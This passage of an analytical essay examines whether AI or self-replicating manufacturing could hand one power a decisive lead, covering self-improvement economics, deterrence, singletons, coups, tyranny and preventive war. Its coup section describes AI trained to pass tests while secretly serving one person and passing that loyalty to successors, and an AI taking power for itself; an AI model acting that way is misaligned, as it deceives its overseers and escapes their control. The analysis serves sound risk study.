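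The military value of a 33-year lead is less clear. The armed forces of 1958 would have had no hope in a conventional battle against those that defeated Iraq in 1991. But the major powers of 1958 already had hydrogen bombs, and an enemy from 1991 could not have been sure of stopping them all. A leader whose research is decades ahead also still has to build the weapons, and if its manufacturing capacity doubles only once a year, rivals will have time to notice.

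### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Nobody has observed a tenfold acceleration of science in general. Microsoft's chief executive has set that goal for chemistry and materials science, where he wants to fit the next 250 years of progress into 25. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), contrasts this goal with a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science down if it made good predictions from wrong theories and so kept researchers attached to them. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

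*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. In the paper's model, each improvement in algorithms usually makes the next one harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. But it also makes AI systems more capable, so they do more of the research.

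Progress in algorithms can sustain its own acceleration if s + r × c > 1. Here s is the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when algorithms get 1 per cent better, leaving aside any help from AI. The term r × c adds that help. The same 1 per cent gain in algorithms raises AI capability by c per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in capability increases the flow of improvements by r per cent. Suppose s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so when algorithms are 10 per cent better, new improvements arrive only about 8 per cent faster, and percentage growth slows. If AI became twice as useful in research, r would be 1.6, the total would be 1.2, and growth would speed up without outside help.

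The team then estimated the strength of this loop, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. They found that the condition holds if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Over a ten-point rise, productivity would grow to about 2.4 times its original level at 9 per cent per point, compared with about four times at 15 per cent.

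On this estimate, AI research is not yet accelerating by itself, but it is close to doing so. Cunningham and colleagues call the 9 per cent figure a rough calculation, and they see ample evidence that the return has risen lately. But research might run short of something AI cannot supply, such as computers for experiments, good data or human judgement about which ideas to pursue. A leader with plenty of AI researchers but too few chips would gain much less than the table shows. A laggard with too few chips might be unable to accelerate at all, which would put it in the table's first row.

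Progress can also be fast without a self-sustaining loop. The time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, halving about every nine months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that exceeds one when each improvement leads to further improvements faster than research gets harder. In that model, AI research can cross this threshold before anyone sees it accelerate. A government that waited for visible acceleration in a rival's products might therefore lose the first few months, when the gap begins to open.

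Even if progress accelerates, it might do so in only a few fields. AI could become much better at improving the algorithms used to train AI and only a little better at designing aircraft or finding submarines. A state might then be 33 years ahead in machine learning and two years ahead in everything its armed forces use. But Pruet and colleagues point out that different abilities have so far tended to improve together. If that continues, the first group to reach one important threshold will probably be the first to reach many.

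They also report that only a few countries produce the most advanced models, though many groups are not far behind. If the next important threshold requires far more computing than anyone has used so far, they think only the United States and perhaps China could reach it. If it requires little, small groups might reach it too. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) sets out measures to keep America in the lead and repeats President Trump's declaration that the country will win the AI race.

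### Why several powers might arrive together

Gubrud thought no country would get far ahead in molecular manufacturing. Universities and companies in many countries were already working on the chemistry, electronics and biotechnology that might lead to assemblers. He also expected the cost to rise steeply for a country that wanted them early. A government might spend a fortune to get an assembler a few years before its rivals, while they waited for general scientific progress to make the job cheaper.

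The United States paid for the atomic bomb because it feared that an enemy would build one first. Gubrud expected that, without a similar threat, sceptics would keep government budgets small and commercial firms would develop the technology in several countries at about the same time. Even countries that could not afford a Manhattan Project might then be only a few years behind.

By his own arithmetic, however, a few years is an enormous lead for self-replicating factories. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he accepted that a country which beat the rest would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from rising. He doubted that it would, because nuclear weapons would deter it for a long time, politicians might lack the nerve to attack a large arsenal, and a democracy would hesitate to start an unprovoked war even against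 a country that had lost its nuclear weapons. Apart from deterrence, these are reasons to expect the leader to show restraint, which a rival might not want to rely on.

### Can one project outrun the world?

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI would be an exception to the usual pattern, in which technologies spread before anyone can use them to dominate. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected one AI's abilities to rise within weeks or hours until it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular manufacturing.

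Yudkowsky thought the history of economic growth was a poor guide to what an AI would do if it could rewrite its own program, because past inventors never improved their own brains. People invented writing and science, but a modern engineer has much the same brain as the first farmers. Such an AI would improve its own ability to invent, and each improvement would help it find the next.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a long public exchange. He called the theory new and untested, and thought it fitted history badly. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, but on Yudkowsky's view the arrival of humans should have mattered far more. Hanson attributed farming to the slow accumulation of knowledge about plants and animals, and guessed that industry grew from networks of specialists. He also complained that Yudkowsky had explained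 why growth might be fast but not why a single group would get most of the benefit. This complaint matters more for states, because even very fast growth gives nobody a decisive advantage if everyone shares it.

Yudkowsky answered later that year by sorting technologies into three groups. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody comes to dominate, even if every project keeps its results secret. In the second, a project can pull ahead by building on its own secret results, but not if the leading projects share what they learn. In the third and most dangerous group, progress includes sudden jumps, so even after every project has shared everything, one further discovery would let the project that made it take over the world if it chose to. He thought molecular manufacturing probably belonged in the second group and AI in the third.

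If Hanson was right about molecular manufacturing, governments could cause one power to win by expecting it to happen. States that expect a fight for dominance stop sharing results, and the leader's private advances then start to compound. Hanson feared this outcome and warned against describing any new technology as a total war. He added that governments tend to overestimate both the advantage of going first and the harm of letting someone else lead.

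The two also disagreed about self-sufficiency. A project that makes all its own parts can improve every one of them in secret, while one that buys chips from abroad has to wait for its suppliers to improve them. Hanson saw no reason why automated factories should make everything themselves, since different groups could automate different stages and ship parts to one another, as firms do now. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does nearly all its work on its own processors, even though it could send hard tasks to specialised machines elsewhere. AI development today looks more like Hanson's picture, because the leading companies depend on chips that no country can make entirely by itself.

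In Hanson's favourite example, brain emulation, the size of a lead depends on which technology arrives last. An emulation would be a computer copy of a human brain, and building one would require detailed scans, good models of brain cells and cheap computing. If the scans and models come first, early emulations will be slow and expensive, and will replace human workers gradually as computers get cheaper. But if computers are already cheap when one group makes the last breakthrough in modelling, that group can immediately run a great many emulations and become enormously rich.

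The same reasoning applies to assemblers and AI. A leader gains most when everything is ready except an idea that it can keep secret, and less when the last missing piece is expensive equipment that rivals can see and buy. So far, the first developers to reach each new level of AI have spent enormous sums on computing, although algorithms have also improved very quickly.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later argued for gradual change, expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. Every government would notice that, and rivals would have several years to invest, spy or form alliances before growth became faster. But Christiano gave fast change about a one-in-three chance, which is high enough for a defence ministry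 to plan for it.

### Outgrowing rivals without fighting them

A country might gain a decisive lead without using weapons. Forethought considers whether one country could come to produce almost everything in the world by growing faster than the rest. An economy that can build its own workers might grow faster the larger it gets. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and that one country is twice as large as another, so they start by growing at 4 and 2 per cent a year. The larger economy would be six times the size of the smaller after 20 years, and eleven times after 22 and a half. The formula gives the larger country infinite output after 25 years, so real growth would have to depart from it before then.

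If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow as a single large economy, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them all. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, which might have to rediscover how to make the most advanced chip-making machines. But if its output doubled every few months or weeks, the leader could recover from even a large loss fairly soon.

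Copying is a more serious obstacle. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Customers can train their own models on the answers of an AI they have paid to use, and rivals can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI that can plan and design is worth more to firms with factories, machines and workers to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, American AI teaches German workers to build better robots in existing German factories, and Germany then owns the robots that build the next generation.

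Knowledge can also spread without theft. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages safely, and kept it secret for years until outside researchers published the same idea. Pruet and colleagues point out that a capable enough AI might independently discover other technical secrets. A lagging power with good AI of its own would then not need spies to learn them.

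A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would stop leaking during an intelligence explosion. AI systems would hold the sensitive knowledge, leaving no employees to bribe, and a leader with better AI would be harder to hack. The commenter thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument about leaks is plausible for secrets inside a data centre if the AI systems obey their owners, but the rule-breaking that Rendall and colleagues describe makes that less certain. The argument also does not cover products that the leader sells.

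To keep its lead, a country would have to give up sales, police its own companies and probably exclude friendly democracies. Forethought thinks this is more likely if a small group seizes power in the leading country, or if a group of allies shuts out rivals for security reasons. Western limits on chip exports to China are a mild version of allies shutting out a rival.

Even a company might gain a decisive lead, though the essay considers this unlikely. The world has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month would have more than $400 trillion in nine months. This would require factories that double much faster than most estimates suggest, and a government that did not intervene.

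A leader that got far ahead could make its position last by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If other countries reached the same technical level later, they would find most of the rest already in use.

### Could a leader defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country with a tenth of the leader's economic output can still destroy the leader's cities, so a decisive advantage requires some way to find, disable or survive that country's nuclear weapons.

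The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on their missile submarines being hard to find. As an illustration, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. Researchers are already using AI to pick out a submarine's magnetic traces from background noise and to look for materials that would make very sensitive detectors practical at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough in those materials. Faster science would also help navies hide their submarines, though they cannot replace a fleet as quickly as an opponent can improve its sensors.

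Gubrud considered several other threats. Tiny machines might slip into a laggard's territory and disable its weapons on command. If the laggard discovered them, it would have to decide whether they were there to spy, which governments usually tolerate, or to begin an attack. Assemblers could also make small, capable interceptors in almost any number and dig deep shelters for a whole population within days. The shelters would not save the cities, but they would reduce deaths if a few warheads got through, so a leader might consider a war survivable.

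To disarm an enemy safely, these methods would have to work almost perfectly. If the laggard has 100 warheads and the leader wants a 90 per cent chance that none will explode on its territory, the leader has to stop each one with a probability of about 99.9 per cent. It could do this by destroying 99 per cent of them before launch and intercepting 90 per cent of the rest. Against 1,000 warheads, the required figure is 99.99 per cent. The calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, but a hidden flaw in the laggard's command network might disable its whole arsenal at once, or one good decoy might fool every interceptor. The leader could not test its complete system against a real enemy beforehand, so it would have to trust its simulations.

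A lagging state can make itself harder to disarm. Gubrud suggested that it build more warheads, hide them better and develop missiles designed to penetrate defences. He thought a state with America's resources could produce hundreds of thousands of warheads without any new technology. Radiation would also be especially damaging to early molecular machines, so nuclear weapons might work well against the forces sent to stop them. Gubrud believed a large enough lead would allow one country to disarm all the others, but he thought it implausible that rivals would stand still long enough for any country to gain one.

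The leader's armed forces would also have to learn to use what its scientists had invented. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on how well the military absorbed it. A navy may take years to adopt a new sensor, train crews and trust the results enough to risk a nuclear war on them. If AI does not speed up these steps too, a research lead of 33 years could shrink to a few years of usable advantage.

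A laggard may also have too little time to build more warheads. The build-up that Gubrud thought possible for China or India would take about a decade, while the leader's acceleration might last only a year or two. To have a larger arsenal in time, the laggard would have to start building it long before anyone knew whether the leader's machines would work.

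## What would follow if one power did become dominant?

If a leader overcomes these obstacles and can disarm every rival with acceptable losses, it has nobody left to race against, and no other state can hope to win a major war against it. But nobody outside the leading state can stop its government from doing harm. Writers who agree on both points still disagree about whether dominance would be safer than rivalry, mainly because they differ on how the winning government would behave.

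### The case for a single decision-maker

The unstable confrontation that Gubrud described requires at least two armed sides. A dominant power has no equal whose factories might start doubling first, so it can wait. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. For example, the next generation of AI might take one year to build in a hurry or five years with thorough testing. A developer in a close race would expect to lose if it took five years, but a dominant power could take that long, provided it stopped everyone else from building the same thing in the meantime.

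AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so to stop everyone else from doing it, the dominant power would have to watch both all over the world. It could use the same inspectors and surveillance to find secret opposition newspapers as well as secret laboratories.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called the most complete form of such control a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. Bostrom also included a moral code, if enough people followed and enforced it for the whole world to act together.

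A state with a decisive advantage would become a singleton if it used its lead to keep other countries from ever catching up. Bostrom thought this plausible after a breakthrough in AI or molecular manufacturing. The state might instead leave other countries their governments, weapons and research, in which case it would not be a singleton.

All singletons can solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. Bostrom's examples include arms races with weapons based on molecular manufacturing and a wasteful scramble for resources in space. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, adds that the danger of nuclear war would fade and that workable rules for AI and synthetic biology would become at least conceivable.

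Bostrom also hoped that a singleton could prevent one state or elite from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. It could do so only if it already existed when the technology arrived, so this part of his case supports a world authority that states create together in advance. He thought such an authority might also share the benefits more fairly. A state that won the race and imposed its rule would end the arms race too, but it would be doing what the early singleton was supposed to prevent.

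### When a state no longer needs its people

Governments have always depended on large numbers of people. To raise taxes and armies, rulers have had to leave people able to earn a living and keep soldiers reasonably loyal. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that assemblers and AI together would end this dependence. Most people in most states, he observed, are workers, children who will become workers, or adults raising those children. Assemblers could make and grow things without workers, and AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders, so a state with both could prosper after getting rid of some or all of its population.

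Drexler thought history gave good reason to worry. Totalitarian states in the twentieth century killed millions of their own citizens, even though they still needed workers and killing on that scale was hard to organise. Advanced technology would make such killing easy, and the state would no longer need its citizens' labour.

Drexler did not think every state would behave like this. He thought it would depend on whether the state existed to serve its people or the people existed to serve the state. Norway and Saudi Arabia both earn large oil revenues from a small part of their workforce and spend much of the money on their citizens, but only Norwegians can vote their government out. The comparison is only partial, because even the Saudi monarchy needs human soldiers and police, and a government with Drexler's machines would not.

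Drexler concluded that an oppressive state must not take the lead. This remedy gives democracies a reason to race, and it works only if the winner remains a democracy. He also proposed *active shields*, automatic defences with built-in limits that would make them hard to use for attack. If the shields worked, a democracy could protect itself without threatening everyone else.

### How a small group could take over

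*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a leading democracy might stop being one. People who want to seize a country usually need many others to help, or at least to stand aside. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people might not need anyone else's cooperation.

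The simplest route is for a head of state to insist that military and government AI obey him personally. He might present this as ordinary command authority. Human officers who refuse an illegal order can still hinder it while machines do a tenth of the work, but hardly at all once machines do nearly all of it.

Another route would be invisible to the government. Someone at an AI company could train a system to behave normally in tests while secretly serving that person. If the system then helped to design its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them. An army might buy the resulting systems and deploy them widely before anybody noticed.

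A few executives or officials might also have sole use of the most capable systems. They could set a vast number of copies to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while the courts and the rest of the government used older models. If research ran at 100 times the old pace, four months of sole use would put the group about 33 years of progress ahead of its own government.

Davidson and his co-authors proposed that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, inspect models for hidden loyalties and protect the training process from tampering. Companies would also disclose what their systems can do and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful abilities, so that no small group has sole access. Governments would require military AI to follow the law and would buy it from more than one supplier.

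These safeguards look sensible, but they have to be in place before anyone has the means to seize power, which is when delay is most dangerous for a country in a race. Keeping a lead also conflicts with preventing a coup. A government that hides its best models from foreign spies will probably also hide them from most legislators and outside experts, who are the people most likely to notice a plot.

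People who used AI to seize power might not keep it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that they would have to trust AI to take power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it while it did so. An AI with its own aims could then take power for itself. If the commenter is right, good safeguards against human coups would also reduce the risk of losing control to AI.

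### Could tyranny become permanent?

Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, according to *The totalitarian threat*, economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. He thinks most of the brutality was unnecessary for keeping power and was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's Reich fell after less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In chapter extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

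Caplan bases his answer on succession. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, but the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because later leaders did not share the founders' zeal. A regime could try to raise more committed successors by shielding them from foreign ideas. But as long as freer countries exist, a state that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind them. The regime therefore has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and they discover that people there live better.

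A dominant totalitarian state would escape this dilemma. It could isolate its future leaders without falling behind anyone, and no foreign army could overthrow it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists popular resistance as another way such regimes have ended, but a government with loyal machines and good surveillance might suppress it.

Technology could also make succession easier to manage. In another extract published by Econlib, Caplan suggested that a regime might use genetic tests to keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the ruling party. More directly, a dictator might hand control of the army and police to AI that would keep following his instructions after he died, even if his successors doubted them.

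Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008). In his chapter, he put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relied on outside rivals to prevent permanent tyranny. His main safeguard was therefore to keep the world divided into many countries, and he warned that uniting them against a global threat could be more dangerous than the threat itself.

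The 25 per cent figure is the closest to the case of a dominant power, but Caplan was considering all the ways in which the world might come under one government over many centuries. The figure does not account for what sort of government would win a race lasting a few months. Someone might reasonably lower it if they expect a stable democracy to win, or raise it if they expect a coup on the way.

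Readers of the Econlib extracts disagreed about whether a planned democratic world government would be safer. One warned that officials already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also stresses that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. Another reader replied that a would-be despot could not use a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. This is little reassurance, because Stalin found most of his victims at home. He often accused them of working for foreigners, but a tyrant without foreigners to blame could accuse people of plotting among themselves.

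### Is a world with one great power peaceful?

Political scientists have argued about a milder form of dominance, which they call *unipolarity*, since the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only great power. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this arrangement would be durable and peaceful. No other state could expect to win a war or a long contest against the United States, so none would start one. The United States could also calm quarrels between other countries, because everyone would know that whichever side it backed would win. Wohlforth saw American withdrawal from world affairs as the main threat to this peace.

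In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro agreed that great powers cannot fight one another when only one exists, but he expected other wars. During the Cold War, a weak country that quarrelled with one superpower could often turn to the other, and the danger of a clash between them gave both superpowers reason to be careful. After 1991, a country such as Iraq or Serbia had no comparable protector.

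If the dominant power wants only to keep things as they are, weak states still cannot be certain of this, so some will build up their forces to be safe. Others will try small changes, such as moving a border, to see how much it tolerates. The dominant power may respond to either by going to war. It will fight more such wars if it wants to improve its position. If the dominant power withdraws instead, regional powers may fight one another because it no longer restrains them.

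Monteiro supported his argument with figures on wars between states. The last column below adds the average interval between wars that involved a great power.

| Period | Share of great powers' years spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Average interval between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 18 per cent | 33 | 4 years |
| 1946–1989, two great powers | 16 per cent | 3 | 15 years |
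| 1990–2011, one great power | 59 per cent | 4 | 5½ years |

The 59 per cent describes only one country, the United States, which was at war in 13 of those 22 years. The war in Afghanistan alone covered 11 of the 13. Measured by calendar years, wars involving a great power were slightly less frequent than before 1945 and nearly three times as frequent as during the Cold War. None of the four wars resembled a world war. Monteiro considered the unipolar period too short for a proper test, but the figures do show that having only one great power did not bring general peace.

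In *Review of Unrest Assured* (2012), Wohlforth accepted much of the criticism. He conceded that his theory covered only conflict among major powers, and that even there it had to assume the leader would choose to provide security in the most important regions. Wohlforth and his critic therefore agreed that having one great power makes the largest wars very unlikely but does much less to prevent wars between the leader and weak states.

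Neither theory applies easily to dominance gained within months. Monteiro said that his theory would no longer hold if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad. He also assumed that the other eight nuclear powers could still deter the United States. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), he argued that this might help a unipolar world last, because a rising country with nuclear weapons is already safe and has little need to challenge the leader as long as the leader lets its economy grow.

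A decisive advantage would take that safety away. China and Russia would be in the position Iraq was in in 1991, unable to deter the leader and without a protector. They would have all the reasons to rearm that Monteiro describes, and far more factories and engineers than Iraq had. If the leader were determined to prevent them from rearming, the wars Monteiro associated with weak states could also involve strong ones.

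Wohlforth's argument for peace would also become stronger in one respect, since resisting a dominant power would be even more hopeless than resisting the United States was in 1999. But the argument depends on other governments knowing that resistance is hopeless. In 1999 they could count American aircraft carriers and had watched the Gulf War. A state whose advantage came from new machines never used in war might have to demonstrate them, possibly by attacking a country that doubted them. On this reasoning, the first months of dominance would be the most dangerous, and war between states would become less likely after the demonstration.

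If the leader then disarmed everyone else, wars between states would largely cease. People could still rebel, and the dominant power could still use force against them. Because Monteiro's figures and Wohlforth's theory concern relations between states, Caplan's questions about government would be more relevant here.

### One power's mistakes and many powers' mistakes

When a country adopts a ruinous economic system, outside influences usually help to correct it. Bostrom observed that rivals may overtake or invade the country, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may gradually filter in. More successful societies also give its reformers an example to point to. None of these corrections would operate in a bad singleton.

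On the other hand, a world of many powers contains more governments that could make a terrible mistake. This matters more the further the damage spreads, and if one state loses control of a self-replicating weapon or a very capable AI, everyone may suffer. Suppose each power has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster in a century. With ten powers acting independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single dominant power.

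Bad government mostly harms the people who live under it. If each of ten equally populous states has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant, the average share of humanity that suffers is 10 per cent, the same as if a single world state ran that risk. But the chance that all ten would fall is only about one in ten billion, so there would almost always be free countries left to help the others recover.

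How long a bad government lasts can matter more than how likely a good one is to turn bad. If a good government turns bad with probability *a* each year and a bad one recovers with probability *b*, then in the long run the country is badly governed for a fraction *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the time. With *a* at 1 per cent and *b* at 5 per cent, that is one year in six. If losing all outside help cuts *b* to 0.1 per cent, it is about ten years in eleven. To get back to one year in six, the dominant power would have to become fifty times less likely to turn bad.

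These probabilities are only illustrations, and a state that is racing may be more careless than one that is not. But they explain why people who mainly fear accidents tend to prefer one careful power, while people who mainly fear tyranny tend to prefer many. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself so that they could learn from one another's failures. This could help correct honest mistakes, but it would be little use against a later government that wanted to abolish those societies and had the power to do it.

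### Why good intentions cannot reassure a rival

Whether one power's dominance would be good or bad depends heavily on which power it is. A country with independent courts, a free press and fair elections seems much more likely to share the benefits of its power than a dictatorship. But elections and courts have worked in countries where the government also needed its citizens' labour and its soldiers' consent, and nobody knows how well they would work where the government needed neither.

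Rival states would be even less certain of the dominant power's character, because an honest power and a dishonest one would make the same promises. Monteiro argued that uncertainty about a power's intentions grows when it has no equal, because so little prevents it from changing them. The United States, for example, spent the 1990s trying to preserve existing arrangements in most regions, but within two years of the attacks of September 2001 it had overthrown the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq.

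A sincere promise does not bind the next government, or a small group that seizes power from this one. Suppose Chinese leaders were 95 per cent sure that the present American government meant well, but saw a 2 per cent chance each year that a hostile one would replace it. They would then put the odds of America remaining benign for thirty years at only about even. American leaders could make the same calculation about China. If each side thinks the other oppressive, Drexler's warning against letting an oppressive state take the lead gives both a reason to race.

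Even if the leader's government never changed, the leader and its rivals could disagree about what counts as benign. A dominant power that enforced safety rules would inspect foreign laboratories and close some of them, which its own citizens might consider prudent but the people who worked there might consider conquest. The leader could reassure its rivals more by leaving them able to retaliate, but then it would no longer be dominant.

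## Would rivals attack before a leader pulled away?

A rival that cannot trust a future dominant power may still be able to stop it from becoming dominant. While two powers are roughly equal and expect to stay so, neither has much reason to fight now rather than later. Once one of them holds a decisive advantage, the other has little hope of winning. In between, the lagging power can still do great harm and knows that it will soon lose the chance. The transition could therefore be more dangerous than either rivalry or dominance, even if neither government is reckless.

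### Why a promise would not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would normally leave both better off. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why sensible governments might fight anyway. Each may hide or exaggerate its strength, so the other misjudges what it would accept. They may also know of a settlement both prefer to war, but not trust each other to keep it.

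Political scientists call this lack of trust the *commitment problem*. It is worst when power is shifting quickly from a declining state to a rising one. The declining state may be growing too, only more slowly. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee. Both know it would be worthless once the rising state became dominant, because no court or police force could make that state keep its word.

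### A worked example

Robert Powell set out the mathematics in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's. The whole future stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and the winner of a war would keep all of it permanently. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 if it fought today, but only 0.2 if it fought next year, after its rival's breakthrough. Each side would also lose 1 from the fighting itself.

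The declining state can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from fighting now. The rising state has to offer at least that much to keep the peace. It can hand over all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. But from next year it could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by going to war, so nobody would believe a promise to settle for less. That leaves at most 3 for the declining state, worth 2.7 today. The best believable peace is therefore worth 3.7 to the declining state, less than the 6 it expects from war, so it fights.

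This leaves both sides worse off. The rising state can expect only 2 from a war today, so a deal that gave it 3 and the declining state 7 would suit them both. But a year later, the rising state's share under the deal would be worth about 3.3, while it could expect 7 from a war.

A more expensive war changes the answer:

| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Best believable peace | Declining state's better choice |
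|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.7 | Fight |
| 2 | 5 | 4.6 | Fight |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 | Peace |
| 5 | 2 | 7.3 | Peace |

The break-even cost is about 2.2 for each side. This example gives fighting a fixed cost, whereas in Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction of the prize. With the same odds, Powell's model leads to war unless fighting would destroy at least about 30 per cent of the prize's value.

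His general rule is that states fight if one side's prospects from war improve, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together would save by keeping the peace. If each side would lose 1 by fighting, peace saves 2. The rising state's prospects improve from 2 to 7, or 6.3 after discounting. That gain of 4.3 is more than 2, so the states fight. If each side would lose 3, peace saves 6 and the gain is only 4.5, so the condition for war isn't met.

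The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.7 to 0.2 took ten years, at five percentage points a year, the two states could avoid war even if fighting did damage of only 1 to each. The rising state could hand over the entire benefit for the first three years and a shrinking share after that, and the declining state would never do better by fighting. If the fall took one week, the rising state could hand over only about a fiftieth of a year's benefit beforehand, and the best peace would be worth about 3 to the declining state. On this account, self-replicating factories and an intelligence explosion are dangerous because they would leave the rising state so little time to compensate the declining one.

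### Could the leader buy its rival off?

Only one state can be dominant, but Powell argues that this does not rule out a deal. In the example, the states could draw lots for the whole prize, with a 70 per cent chance for the declining state. The draw would be worth 7 to the declining state and 3 to the rising one, compared with 6 and 2 from a war at the same odds. But whichever state lost the draw would still have an army and no reason to respect the result.

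A leader might offer computer chips instead, or access to its best AI models, but either would change the balance of power. Fearon studied a similar problem in a model of two states bargaining over land that also has military value. He found that they never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. War becomes possible when one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Powell shows that the jump has to be fairly large. By his formula, if war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, war is certain only if the jump is at least 25 percentage points.

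A leader can share chips a few thousand at a time and watch what happens, but it can't share a finished model gradually, because the laggard either has a copy or doesn't. A leader that would happily trade chips for peace might therefore refuse to trade the model.

Even without an agreement, a trailing power might not attack if it expected to copy the leader's technology. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that China might let American firms reach AGI first, take what it can by espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use. China would then have a reason not to attack, because an attack would interrupt the supply of technology it was copying.

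If the laggard expected copying to keep its odds at 0.5 after the breakthrough instead of 0.2, the best peace in the first row of the table would be worth 6.4, and the laggard would no longer have a reason to fight. A leader that shut out every spy would make its lead more secure but would also remove one of its rival's reasons to wait.

### Would nuclear retaliation prevent an attack?

Nuclear weapons can raise the cost of war far above 3, since an attacker might lose its largest cities within hours. Based on the figures in the table, that should make peace easy to keep.

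The table assumes, however, that war would do the leader as much damage after the breakthrough as before it. Suppose war would do each side 3 in damage today, but the breakthrough would let the leader disarm the laggard and fight unharmed. The leader could then expect 8 from a war next year, so the best peace would be worth only 2.8 to the laggard, which would do better to fight now for 4. The threat of nuclear retaliation therefore discourages preventive war as long as both sides expect it to outlast the breakthrough. If the laggard expects its deterrent to expire, it has a reason to act while the deterrent still works.

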